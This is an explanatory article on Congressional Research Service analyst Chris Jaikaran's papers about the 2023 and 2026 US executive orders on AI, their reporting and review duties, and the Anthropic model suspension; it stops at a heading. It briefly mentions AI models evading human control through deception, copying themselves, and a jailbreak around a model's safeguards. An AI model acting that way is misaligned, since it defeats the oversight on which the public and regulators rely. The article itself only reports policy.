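# Chris Jaikaran's Congressional Research Service analyses of AI and cybersecurity

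## Who Chris Jaikaran is and how the Congressional Research Service works

Chris Jaikaran is a specialist in cybersecurity policy at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the part of the Library of Congress that researches policy for members and committees of Congress. He has worked on computer security at CRS since at least 2017. CRS analysts explain laws, agencies and presidential actions to lawmakers of both parties. They also describe options for Congress without recommending any.

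Jaikaran wrote or co-wrote three papers mainly about artificial intelligence (AI). One, written with Laurie Harris, summarizes Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. A later president can revoke it, as President Trump did with this one on January 20, 2025. Another explains Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The most recent is about removing Chinese AI models from federal agencies.

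CRS papers don't argue a case the way a think-tank brief does. Readers need to know some of the service's rules to see what Jaikaran contributed to these three papers.

### The documented career

There is little public information about Jaikaran, and his papers give only his name and job title, so the titles are the best guide to his career. He was an "Analyst in Cybersecurity Policy" in October 2017 and still had that title in September 2021, when he described how agencies protect their own systems in *Federal Cybersecurity* (Jaikaran, 2021). By August 2023 his title was "Specialist in Cybersecurity Policy", apparently a promotion, and it was the same in May 2026.

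Jaikaran gave his fullest account of his job in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on October 17, 2017, soon after a huge data breach at the credit bureau Equifax. In *Consumer Data Security and the Credit Bureaus*, Jaikaran (2017) told the senators that he researched cybersecurity issues "and their policy implications". The committee's hearing notice, also titled *Consumer Data Security and the Credit Bureaus* (2017), lists two other witnesses: a lawyer appearing for the credit bureaus' trade association and the president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group.

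Jaikaran spent most of the testimony explaining how a breach works and what was publicly known about the one at Equifax. He divided a breach into five steps: the attackers examine the target, exploit a weakness, establish themselves in the network, do what they came to do, and leave on their own terms. He compared each step with the public information about Equifax and noted what was still unknown. The attackers got in through a flaw in a piece of web software for which a patch already existed, but nobody outside the investigation knew how they had then spread through the network. At the end, Jaikaran presented three options for Congress, which he said "are not recommendations from CRS". Lawmakers could authorize a federal agency to examine the credit bureaus' security, regulate the collection and use of personal data in general, or make companies tell consumers where their data comes from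 and how they use it.

His other cybersecurity work is also broad. Jaikaran (2018) coordinated *Cybersecurity*, a survey of the issues before the 115th Congress. *Legislating on Cybersecurity* (Jaikaran, 2024) sets out the areas where lawmakers might act, from training workers to deterring attackers. He also keeps a running list of major cyberattacks.

### Whom the service works for, and what limits it

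The notice at the end of Jaikaran's 2017 testimony, which CRS still prints on its papers, describes the service as "nonpartisan shared staff" to committees and members, working "solely at the behest of and under the direction of Congress". Because the staff is shared, the same analyst serves a committee's chair and the senior member of the opposing party, and a paper that took sides would be of little use to one of them. The 1970 law that gave CRS its present name requires it to help Congress without partisan bias.

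The public is a secondary audience. In the same notice, CRS tells readers not to rely on its information for anything beyond public understanding of what it has provided to Congress.

Managers and reviewers at CRS check each draft for accuracy and balance before release. The published paper shows no trace of this review, so readers outside CRS can't tell whether a given phrase in one of Jaikaran's papers is his own or a compromise made in review. This is one reason not to read the papers as personal opinion. Another is the rule against making recommendations.

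Until 2018 CRS gave its papers only to Congress, although members passed many of them on and private websites collected them. A spending law that year, P.L. 115-141, required CRS to post its general papers on a public website. The requirement doesn't cover the confidential memoranda that analysts write for individual members and committees, so any that Jaikaran has written about AI are outside the public record, and they may be a large share of his work.

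CRS also updates papers after publication, keeping the report number but changing the date. Jaikaran's *Cybersecurity* (2023), numbered R46974, covered selected attacks from 2012 to 2022. The later version (Jaikaran, 2026) extends the coverage to 2025 and repeats the earlier paragraph on cyber criminals word for word. Library cataloguers describe Harris and Jaikaran's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on artificial intelligence for Congress* (2023) as "updated irregularly" and note that the CRS website holds every version published since 2018.

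Congressional Research Service (CRS) papers can change between versions, so a citation needs the paper's date as well as its number. The clearest example is a paper Jaikaran didn't write, *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), number IF13217, which came out on May 5, 2026 and dealt with the government's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The May version listed waiting for the courts to settle the legal merits as one option for Congress. By October 14, two courts had ruled, in different directions on different statutes, so the October version instead offered the option of waiting to see whether the two sides reached an agreement or went back to court. It also dropped one of the six closing questions, about the reliability of AI-powered government services, and corrected the date of a British report on AI safeguards from December 2024 to December 2025.

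### Reports, In Focus papers and Insights

The letters before a CRS paper's number show its type. An R marks a CRS Report, the long form. The April 2024 version of Harris and Jaikaran's (2024) report on Biden's order, *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, is about 21 pages long and has footnotes, eight tables and an appendix of abbreviations. Their names and titles appear beside the summary at the front.

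IF stands for In Focus, a briefing paper of about two pages. It has hyperlinks where a Report has footnotes, and the authors' names appear at the end. Jaikaran's papers on Trump's order and on Chinese models are both In Focus papers. A Report has room to go through an executive order task by task, giving the responsible agency and the deadline for each, and to add notes on the awkward cases. Listing the tasks in an In Focus leaves only about a page for everything else, so the author has to choose what else to include.

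Jaikaran also writes Insights, which have the prefix IN and respond quickly to events. The White House released a national cyber strategy on March 6, 2026, and his Insight on it is dated March 11. The In Focus on Trump's AI order came out a little over five weeks after the order.

### Reading a paper for its author's contribution

CRS distinguishes authors from coordinators, who assemble a paper from several people's contributions, as Jaikaran did in 2018. Nothing in a co-written paper, including its author line, shows who wrote which part, so the only safe course is to treat all of the 2023 report by Jaikaran and Harris as joint work. Jaikaran may have written the cybersecurity passages and Harris, an analyst in science and technology policy, the rest, but nothing in the report confirms this.

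Many CRS papers close with a part headed "Considerations for Congress", where lawmakers "might consider" something, "may choose to consider" it, or "could" do it. These phrases leave the choice open. CRS doesn't write "Congress should" on its own account, because that would be a recommendation. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the CRS In Focus on Trump's order, says lawmakers "might consider" whether to keep the voluntary approach to industry or to require testing of certain models before release. It would be wrong to report that CRS prefers either option. In its story on the July version of the Anthropic paper, the trade news site MeriTalk correctly reported that CRS had presented several options and endorsed none.

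CRS authors can be much firmer about facts, and two of Jaikaran's Insights show his own analysis more clearly as a result. In the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025), he wrote that a June 2025 order on cybersecurity "marks a shift from previous administrations". The order kept the text of two earlier orders but edited it line by line, and he read the edits as moving responsibility from federal agencies to industry or removing it altogether. Nine months later, in the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026), he found that all six pillars of the new strategy mirrored earlier government policies, which the administration itself would be unlikely to say. Readers can check both claims by comparing the new documents with the old ones.

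Jaikaran's reports of searches that found nothing are another sign of original work. The 2025 order limited cyber sanctions to foreign persons. Jaikaran wrote that CRS could not find any case of such sanctions against a domestic person, so the change appeared to put existing practice into words. In 2017 he told the Senate that CRS could not identify any case in which the federal consumer-finance regulator had acted on information security, and he pointed to the legal prohibition that probably explained why.

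An analyst also selects which issues to raise. The June 2025 Insight ends with six issues that policymakers may choose to examine. Four concern the effects of a smaller federal role: lower spending, a private sector acting without federal direction, agencies' ability to handle attacks by foreign governments, and cuts to programs and staff. The 2026 Insight lists six questions about letting private companies strike back at hackers, including who would vet the companies and who would be liable, but it does not list the possible benefits.

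The selection shows where Jaikaran, or he and the reviewers, thought Congress had the most left to find out. It isn't good evidence that he dislikes budget cuts or private hacking. The administration was proposing cuts, so a congressional reader would need a list of their implications. And Jaikaran says the debate on striking back has moved slowly because these questions have no answers yet.

### The AI papers under Jaikaran's name

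The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), number R48909, lists CRS's work on AI and was last updated on November 20, 2026. Jaikaran is the first or only author of two of the papers listed. CRS describes the list as a selection of products that focus primarily on AI, excluding those that only touch on it. The list can't serve as a full bibliography, because it also omits the report on Biden's order, which is entirely about AI. CRS gives no reason for the omission, though Trump's revocation of the order may explain it.

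The table below adds that report, along with the two Insights, which deal with AI as one part of cybersecurity policy.

| Number | Paper | Type | Date | Authors | Is AI the main subject? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R47843 | Harris and Jaikaran, on the 2023 order | Report | 2023; later version April 3, 2024 | Laurie Harris and Chris Jaikaran | Yes |
| IN12570 | *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* | Insight | June 18, 2025 | Jaikaran alone | No |
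| IN12667 | *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* | Insight | March 11, 2026 | Jaikaran alone | No |
| IF13268 | *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence: Executive Order 14409 Explained* | In Focus | July 9, 2026 | Jaikaran "et al." | Yes |
| IF13336 | *Removing PRC Artificial Intelligence Models from Federal Agencies* | In Focus | Probably October 14 to November 20, 2026 | Jaikaran alone | Yes |

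The date of the paper on Chinese models (PRC stands for People's Republic of China) is inferred from its place in CRS's list. CRS arranges each part of the list by date, apparently with the newest version first, and it lists this paper above the Anthropic paper, which it updated on October 14.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) lists the paper about Trump's order under Jaikaran's name followed by "et al.", without naming his co-authors. Elsewhere in the list, CRS prints up to three names in full, which suggests that this paper has at least four authors. That pattern may not be reliable, because CRS also uses "et al." for *Cyber and artificial intelligence provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, which a library catalogue credits to just two people (Theohary and Sayler, 2026).

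The two Insights contain a few specific points about AI. In his last cybersecurity order, in January 2025, President Biden told agencies to improve their adoption of AI, particularly for safe applications and for automating security work. According to the June 2025 paper, Trump's edits limited this to automating security. The paper ends with the question of how the nation should use AI for cybersecurity. In the March 2026 paper, the Congressional Research Service reports that the administration wants to speed up the use of AI-enabled security tools on federal networks, and suggests that Congress may choose to examine how AI and automation affect the cyber workforce.

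Two other CRS papers are easy to credit to Jaikaran by mistake. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (IF13151) is close to his field, but Catherine Theohary and Kelley Sayler wrote it. The Anthropic paper is less clear because the November list has it as "by Laurie Harris et al.," though none of the published names is Jaikaran's. Harris and Clare Y. Cho, a specialist in industrial organization, signed the May version, and the political news service Legis1 names the same two for the July 31 version. The October version has a separate section on Anthropic's lawsuits, so CRS may have added one or two legal authors by then.

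## The report on President Biden's 2023 AI order

President Biden's order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 44 pages long in the House of Representatives printing. It assigned work on AI to dozens of federal bodies, with deadlines of 30 to 540 days. Harris and Jaikaran published the first version of their guide to the order, R47843, on November 17, 2023, 18 days after Biden signed it. They updated the guide on April 3, 2024.

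### Eight tables of tasks

The order covers eight policy areas, and Harris and Jaikaran made a table for each. Each row lists the task, the lead agency and any supporting agencies, the due date, the section of the order and sometimes a note. For example, one row shows that section 4.3(a)(ii) required the Treasury to publish best practices for financial institutions on AI-specific cybersecurity risks by March 28, 2024, 150 days after the order.

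| Policy area | Section of the order | Requirements | Federal entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 4 | 27 | Over 30 |
| Innovation and competition | 5 | 21 | 10 |
| Worker support | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| AI bias and civil rights | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Consumer protection | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Privacy | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Federal use of AI | 10 | 29 | 40 |
| International leadership | 11 | 6 | 7 |

Harris and Jaikaran count over 50 federal entities and more than 100 actions in the order. The report's tables have 111 rows in total, and just over half are in the tables on safety and security and on federal use of AI. The federal-use table is less about AI systems than its title suggests, since 15 of its 29 rows are about finding, hiring or training staff who understand AI.

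The authors say they include in the tables only tasks with explicit deliverables and due dates. Short paragraphs below the tables cover actions that Biden only encouraged independent regulators to take. The order's definition of an agency excludes these regulators, so Biden encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider rules on fair competition in AI, and the Federal Communications Commission to act against unwanted AI robocalls, but set no deadline for either.

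The report does not follow this rule strictly. Eleven of the 111 rows have no due date, including the one for an advisory board on AI safety and security. Some binding instructions appear only in the paragraphs below the tables, such as one telling the Commerce Department to promote competition when it carries out the 2022 law on semiconductor funding. At least one item is in neither place. In it, Biden encouraged the federal board on accessibility to seek public views on AI that uses biometric data such as gaze or gait.

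The April 2024 version changed very little. Harris and Jaikaran replaced a draft memorandum on agencies' use of AI with the final one, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget had issued on March 28. They also removed the deadline for public comments on the draft and made small wording changes. They did not change any due dates or add a column showing whether agencies had finished their tasks.

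By then the due dates for 30 rows in the table had passed. The update confirms that one of those tasks, the OMB guidance, was complete, but it does so in the introduction rather than the table. A footnote still describes officials as working on a plan for the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program to share computing power and data with researchers, although the pilot had been due to launch on January 28.

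### The duty to report powerful models

Section 4.2 of the order came closest to regulating AI developers. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defense. He told the Commerce Department to start requiring reports by January 28, 2024.

The duty covered companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The White House defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and uses in many contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

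- making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

Companies had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they protected the training and the weights from theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behavior. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to share the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

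Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. A company could train and release a model without permission as long as it reported. Trump's 2026 order on advanced AI is even less demanding, since it relies on a voluntary review.

Commerce could decide which models and clusters counted, and the order set three thresholds to use until it did. A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, had fast connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. Real training runs don't reach the theoretical maximum, and at a third of it the same run would take about five weeks.

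Computing power is useful as a criterion because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas dangerous abilities may only appear in testing. But it measures danger only indirectly, and the lower biological threshold suggests that the White House knew this.

Harris and Jaikaran cover this in two table rows and a footnote. In the table they note that the threshold "currently exceeds most models in use". In the footnote they go further, quoting researchers who put 10^26 operations at "more than any model trained to date", with OpenAI's GPT-4 just below. If the researchers were right, no existing model had crossed the main threshold in late 2023, and the reporting duty applied mostly to future models. The report leaves out the thresholds for clusters and for biological models, so a congressional aide relying on it wouldn't learn that a much smaller biological model could also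 trigger the reporting duty.

The comparison with existing models is now out of date. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was trained with several times 10^26 operations. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so it is hard to say how far the largest models of 2026 exceed the threshold.

Section 4.2 also dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies. Commerce had to propose rules requiring those companies to report when a foreign person used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It also had to propose identity checks on foreign customers who bought cloud services through foreign resellers. These provisions relied on a different legal authority, which combined the president's emergency economic powers with a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

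### Checking the entries against the order

Many entries match the order exactly, including those on the Treasury's cybersecurity report, the Commerce Department's study of models with publicly available weights, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development's housing guidance. The rows below do not match, and most of the differences would matter to someone using the tables to follow up with an agency.

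| Section | Entry in R47843 | Text of the order |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2(a) | Companies report on training, testing and "data ownership" | Companies report who owns and holds the model weights |
| 4.2(b) | Commerce defines the reporting thresholds by January 28, 2024 | No deadline; interim thresholds apply until Commerce acts |
| 4.4(a)(ii) | Study of AI and biosecurity due February 27, 2024 | Contract for the study due by then; no date for the study |
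| 7.1(b) | Report on AI in criminal justice due October 29, 2023 | Due in 365 days, on October 29, 2024 |
| 8(b)(v) | Strategy for the use of AI in drug development | Strategy for regulating that use |
| 10.1(b)(i) | Chief AI officers at agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act | Chief AI officers at each agency |
| 11(c)(ii) | No date for a global AI research agenda | Due in 365 days, on October 29, 2024 |

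The criminal-justice date, which appears in both versions, looks like a misprint, since it falls the day before Biden signed the order and the same row gives the period as 365 days. Most readers would spot it and correct the year. "Data ownership" is a worse mistake because readers can't detect it from the row. Owning data is different from owning weights, since a company could own a model's weights without owning the text it trained the model on.

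The table's rows on biosecurity and on screening orders for synthetic DNA both list the deadline for starting work as the deadline for finishing it, so the documents in those rows were not yet due on the dates listed. In the screening row, the White House gave NIST 180 days to begin working with industry on technical specifications, but the table lists the specifications themselves as due at the end of that period.

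Harris and Jaikaran also make a small mistake in listing the members of the White House AI Council, which the order created to coordinate the work. They list the head of the Council of Economic Advisers twice and leave out the president's assistant for economic policy.

R47843 is still a useful guide despite these mistakes. It condenses a long legal text into tables that show who had to do what, and the section numbers make any entry easy to check. But the tables follow the order of the sections, so readers had to sort the deadlines by date themselves to see that 34 of the 100 dated rows had a deadline of April 27, 2024, which was 24 days after the updated version came out.

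The report is less useful to a lawmaker deciding what to do about the order. It has no "Considerations for Congress" section. Harris and Jaikaran don't discuss whether the Defense Production Act was a sound basis for the reporting duty, whether Congress might put any of the tasks into law, or whether the tasks would make AI safer. They could have discussed all of these questions without breaking the CRS rule against recommendations. They also don't mention that, under section 13, agencies had to carry out the order "subject to the availability of appropriations", so how much agencies could do depended partly on the money Congress gave them.

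### The deadlines that outlived the order

Some deadlines depended on earlier ones. The longest series of such tasks with set dates concerned labeling AI-generated content. The Commerce Department had 240 days, until June 26, 2024, to report on ways to label such content, detect it and trace its origin. It then had 180 days, until December 23, to write guidance on those methods. OMB had another 180 days, until June 21, 2025, to tell agencies how to label and authenticate their own digital content.

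Harris and Jaikaran calculated the later dates by assuming that each step would finish on time. Under the order, each 180-day period began when the previous step was complete, so a late report would have delayed everything after it. Their table lists the number of days and the starting point beside each date so that readers can recalculate it.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, when OMB still had five months left to complete its step. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists Biden's AI order among the 78 executive actions it revokes. Its opening section criticizes the previous administration's policies on diversity, the border and the climate, and doesn't mention AI.

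Four other dated tasks in the tables also fell after the revocation. Three were due on January 22, two days later:

- Agencies had to review the security risks of their data, in particular whether releasing it could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction.
- Commerce had to report to the president on its work with other countries on AI standards.
- The Department of Homeland Security had to report on cross-border risks to critical infrastructure.

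The fourth was the National Science Foundation's deadline of April 22, 2025 to establish at least four new AI research institutes.

If the misprinted year is read as 2024, the deadlines in 95 of the 100 dated rows had passed before the order ended. The revocation probably mattered more for work without a single end date. Companies were supposed to report on their models "on an ongoing basis", and agencies were supposed to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure at least once a year. The dates in the tables can obscure such duties. For example, the Department of Health and Human Services had to set up an AI task force by January 28, 2024, and the row gives only that date. According to a note beside it, the task force had another year to produce a plan, so the plan was due in late January 2025.

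The White House told two senior officials to review all actions agencies had taken under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate", rather than cancelling them automatically. The civil-rights tasks were in a weaker position than the rest because several of them built on Biden's 2022 order on policing, which Trump also revoked.

R47843 confirms the completion of only one major task, OMB's guidance on agencies' use of AI. The guidance came out on its due date, March 28, 2024, and triggered five more deadlines, including those for chief AI officers and agency AI boards.

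Agencies finished several other large tasks before the revocation. The National Science Foundation launched the research-computing pilot on January 24, 2024. NIST published its risk guidance for generative AI on July 26, the due date, and Commerce released its report on models with publicly available weights four days later. Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October. The reporting duty was the main task left unfinished. Commerce proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order.

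Some of the order's legal basis remained. Harris and Jaikaran note which of its tasks also rest on statutes, which a president can't revoke. The yearly list of agencies' AI uses, for instance, has a basis in the Advancing American AI Act. In a March 17, 2025, letter to the House, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump formally stated that Biden's AI order was no longer in force, but that the 2015 national emergency over cyberattacks, on which the cloud rules were based, "remains in effect".

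## The paper on President Trump's 2026 order on advanced AI

After revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed two major AI orders before his June 2026 order on advanced AI. In Executive Order 14179, of January 23, 2025, he told agencies to undo policies that hindered AI development, and in a December 2025 order he targeted state AI laws. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called the June order a strategic shift from those two because it treats advanced AI as a national security concern. Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). That draft reportedly had a 90-day review period, compared with 30 days in the final order.

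Jaikaran returned to AI with *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service (CRS) paper he wrote with co-authors, dated July 9, 2026. The CRS list of AI papers includes none by him on either of the 2025 AI orders. His June 2025 CRS Insight covers two cybersecurity orders, Biden's Executive Order 14144 and Trump's Executive Order 14306, which amended it.

### How the review works

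The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is only three pages long in the Federal Register. Its main new measure is a pre-release review of models with strong cyber abilities. The review starts with a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests. Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop the benchmark and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting CISA and White House officials.

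The later steps depend on the developer's consent. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which are organizations that get it early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The order has no further step, so a developer could release a model publicly even if reviewers disliked it. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) also says that public release doesn't depend on government approval.

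The paper lists nine tasks. The table below gives the lead agencies as they appear in the order.

| Task | Lead | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritize the defense of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 |
| Prioritize the defense of military systems | Department of Defense | July 2 |
| Issue security directives for civilian agencies and widen access to defensive tools | CISA | July 2 |
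| Form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury | July 2 |
| Look for grant money for AI that detects software flaws | Office of Management and Budget | July 2 |
| Develop the classified benchmark and threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 |
| Design the voluntary framework with developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 |
| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 |
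| Prioritize prosecutions of AI-aided hacking | Attorney General | No date |

Jaikaran and his co-authors got all the dates right, but they don't say whether agencies met the five deadlines that had passed a week before the paper came out.

The paper's summary of the review is less exact. It gives the government "a window of 30 days", but the order says "up to 30 days", so a developer could offer less. The paper also lists two voluntary frameworks, one led by the NSA for pre-release access and another under the Treasury for companies to "disclose their models". The order has only one framework, and the Treasury, the NSA and CISA are jointly responsible for it. A congressional aide working from the paper might ask for two documents and expect a different agency to answer for each.

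More importantly, the paper doesn't mention that the government helps choose the trusted partners, which gives officials some say over who gets a model first. It also omits Trump's instruction to CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered frontier models, where appropriate. The administration therefore wanted to examine these models before others had them and to get them to defenders quickly.

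The paper describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing but doesn't cite the relevant clause, section 3(c). That clause provides only that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement, which leaves officials free to restrict a model under another law. The Commerce Department had already done so by the time the paper appeared.

### Oversight without a license

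The paper interprets the order as treating advanced models as tools with both civilian and military uses, over which early government oversight is desirable. It compares them to the sensors and lasers covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments on exports of arms and dual-use goods. The White House rejects the word "oversight", saying in a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding that it is not overseeing AI models because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The paper's use of the word still seems fair, and Ferren and Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations also read the order as a shift toward federal oversight. The Wassenaar comparison is looser because exporters of those goods often need a license, while developers don't need one under this order.

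Companies that join may get closer security collaboration with defense and civilian agencies, but they may also face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team test results. The paper also describes a risk for everyone involved, which is that federal systems would become a target for attackers if they held sensitive details about many models. It does not mention that the order addresses this risk by requiring confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk protections for access.

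The paper identifies three ways the voluntary design could leave gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. In each case, the government would see too little. The paper doesn't list the opposite danger, that developers might feel unable to refuse.

The paper also notes that some of the tasks resemble those in President Biden's 2023 order, but it doesn't specify which. The closest match for the review is the reporting requirement in Biden's order.

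| | 2023 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Published thresholds for computing power | Classified test of cyber abilities |
| Developer's part | Mandatory reports | Voluntary access |
| What the government gets | Information about training, weights and test results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
| Main risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | No specific statute |
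| Permission needed for release | None | None |

Michelle De Mooy points out in Tech Policy Press that fine-tuning after training can change what a model can do without pushing it over a computing-power threshold. A capability test measures what the model can do, but a developer can't be sure in advance whether its model will qualify, and outsiders can't check a classified test. De Mooy would use either trigger only as a first screen, alongside fuller evaluations and incident reporting.

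Jaikaran and his co-authors see an "apparent shift" from AI safety, such as encoding alignment with human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. The order's text supports this reading, since it never uses the word "safety" and, unlike Biden's 2023 order, doesn't address models that evade human control. Their definition of security fits the order less well, because most of its tasks protect other systems from attackers who use AI. The shift is also partly a change in emphasis, since Biden's order covered cyberattacks and the theft of model weights too.

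The paper also summarizes National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which Trump issued three days after the order. The memorandum directs national security agencies to make sure the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which is close to what many researchers mean by safety. The administration apparently applied that concern only to systems the government would use and left it out of the review of other systems.

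### What the paper asks Congress to consider

Unlike the report on Biden's order, this paper has a section of considerations for Congress, which starts with what Trump left unspecified. The order doesn't define a covered frontier model, and it relies on existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and it couldn't tell how agencies would pay for wider help to states and local authorities. The resources and roles for building the benchmark were also unclear. This is probably the most useful part of the paper for a lawmaker, because Congress controls the money and can question a named agency about each point.

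The authors then ask whether Congress should keep the voluntary approach or require testing of certain models before release. As background, they describe earlier agreements that gave NIST access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and note that these neither provided for public transparency nor included every frontier company. That account was already out of date, since two months earlier Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) had reported new deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a renegotiation of the two older ones. The Commerce Department's testing unit had also published some of its findings, until officials told it to pause while agencies carried out Trump's order, according to Gizmodo.

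The paper cites two proposals for a different approach. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would set out frameworks for transparency, assessment and security testing.

The last consideration is how the voluntary review fits with the administration's other actions, such as "requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier AI model". The paper covers this in one sentence, which leaves out most of what happened.

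On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the directive covered access by foreign nationals, and that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government apparently acted on a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, rather than on a formal test. Access resumed on July 1, after 19 days. The CRS paper does not mention that the suspension involved two models or that it had ended eight days before the paper was published.

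The paper doesn't mention OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released it only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". OpenAI also objected to making such restricted access the long-term default, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch by July 8, the day before the paper's date. CRS's review process may explain why the paper leaves out the clearance, but the limited release was almost two weeks old by the paper's date.

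Even so, the paper was right to suggest that Congress look at how the Anthropic suspension affects "industry compliance and future policymaking". Most of the later argument about the order has been about those effects.

### The framework after August 1

The administration seems to have met the deadline for the framework. The White House says it finalized the text on August 1, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The benchmark is classified, and no public evidence shows whether agencies finished it on time.

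Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that officials went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on August 4. They did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of those terms. If this is accurate, the framework doesn't fill the gap that the CRS authors found in the order, although it was supposed to.

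The paper's warning about narrow criteria also held up. The order applies to "AI models" in general, but the White House excluded open models, whose weights anyone can download, from the framework. These include the leading Chinese models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer argued that a process built on cooperation with developers was never suited to the Chinese models. Hoefer has a point, but the exclusion also covers American open models.

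Whether developers have declined to take part is less clear. Semafor reported industry concern that companies outside the White House meetings might stay away because they knew too little about the framework. Some labs clearly did cooperate. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that the government's index of withheld records includes 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated June 25, one day before OpenAI's limited release and more than a month before the framework was ready. Officials were therefore already running some form of the process that the July paper describes as a plan.

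Outsiders can't judge whether 30 days is long enough, because the government hasn't published any results. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Reviewers would then see nearly the finished product, but developers would have little time to fix any problems the reviewers found. The CRS paper also omits a gap in the framework, which has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that a model causes before its release, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). A breach involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had just shown the need for such a process.

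More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, The Information reported in early November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

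The withheld records include a seven-page framework dated July 31. The government cited only a draft executive order from May 24 as the framework's legal authority. The government gave national security and companies' confidential information as grounds for secrecy. These exemptions under the Freedom of Information Act limit what the public can get, but the Act doesn't authorize agencies to withhold anything from Congress.

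### Voluntary review or required testing

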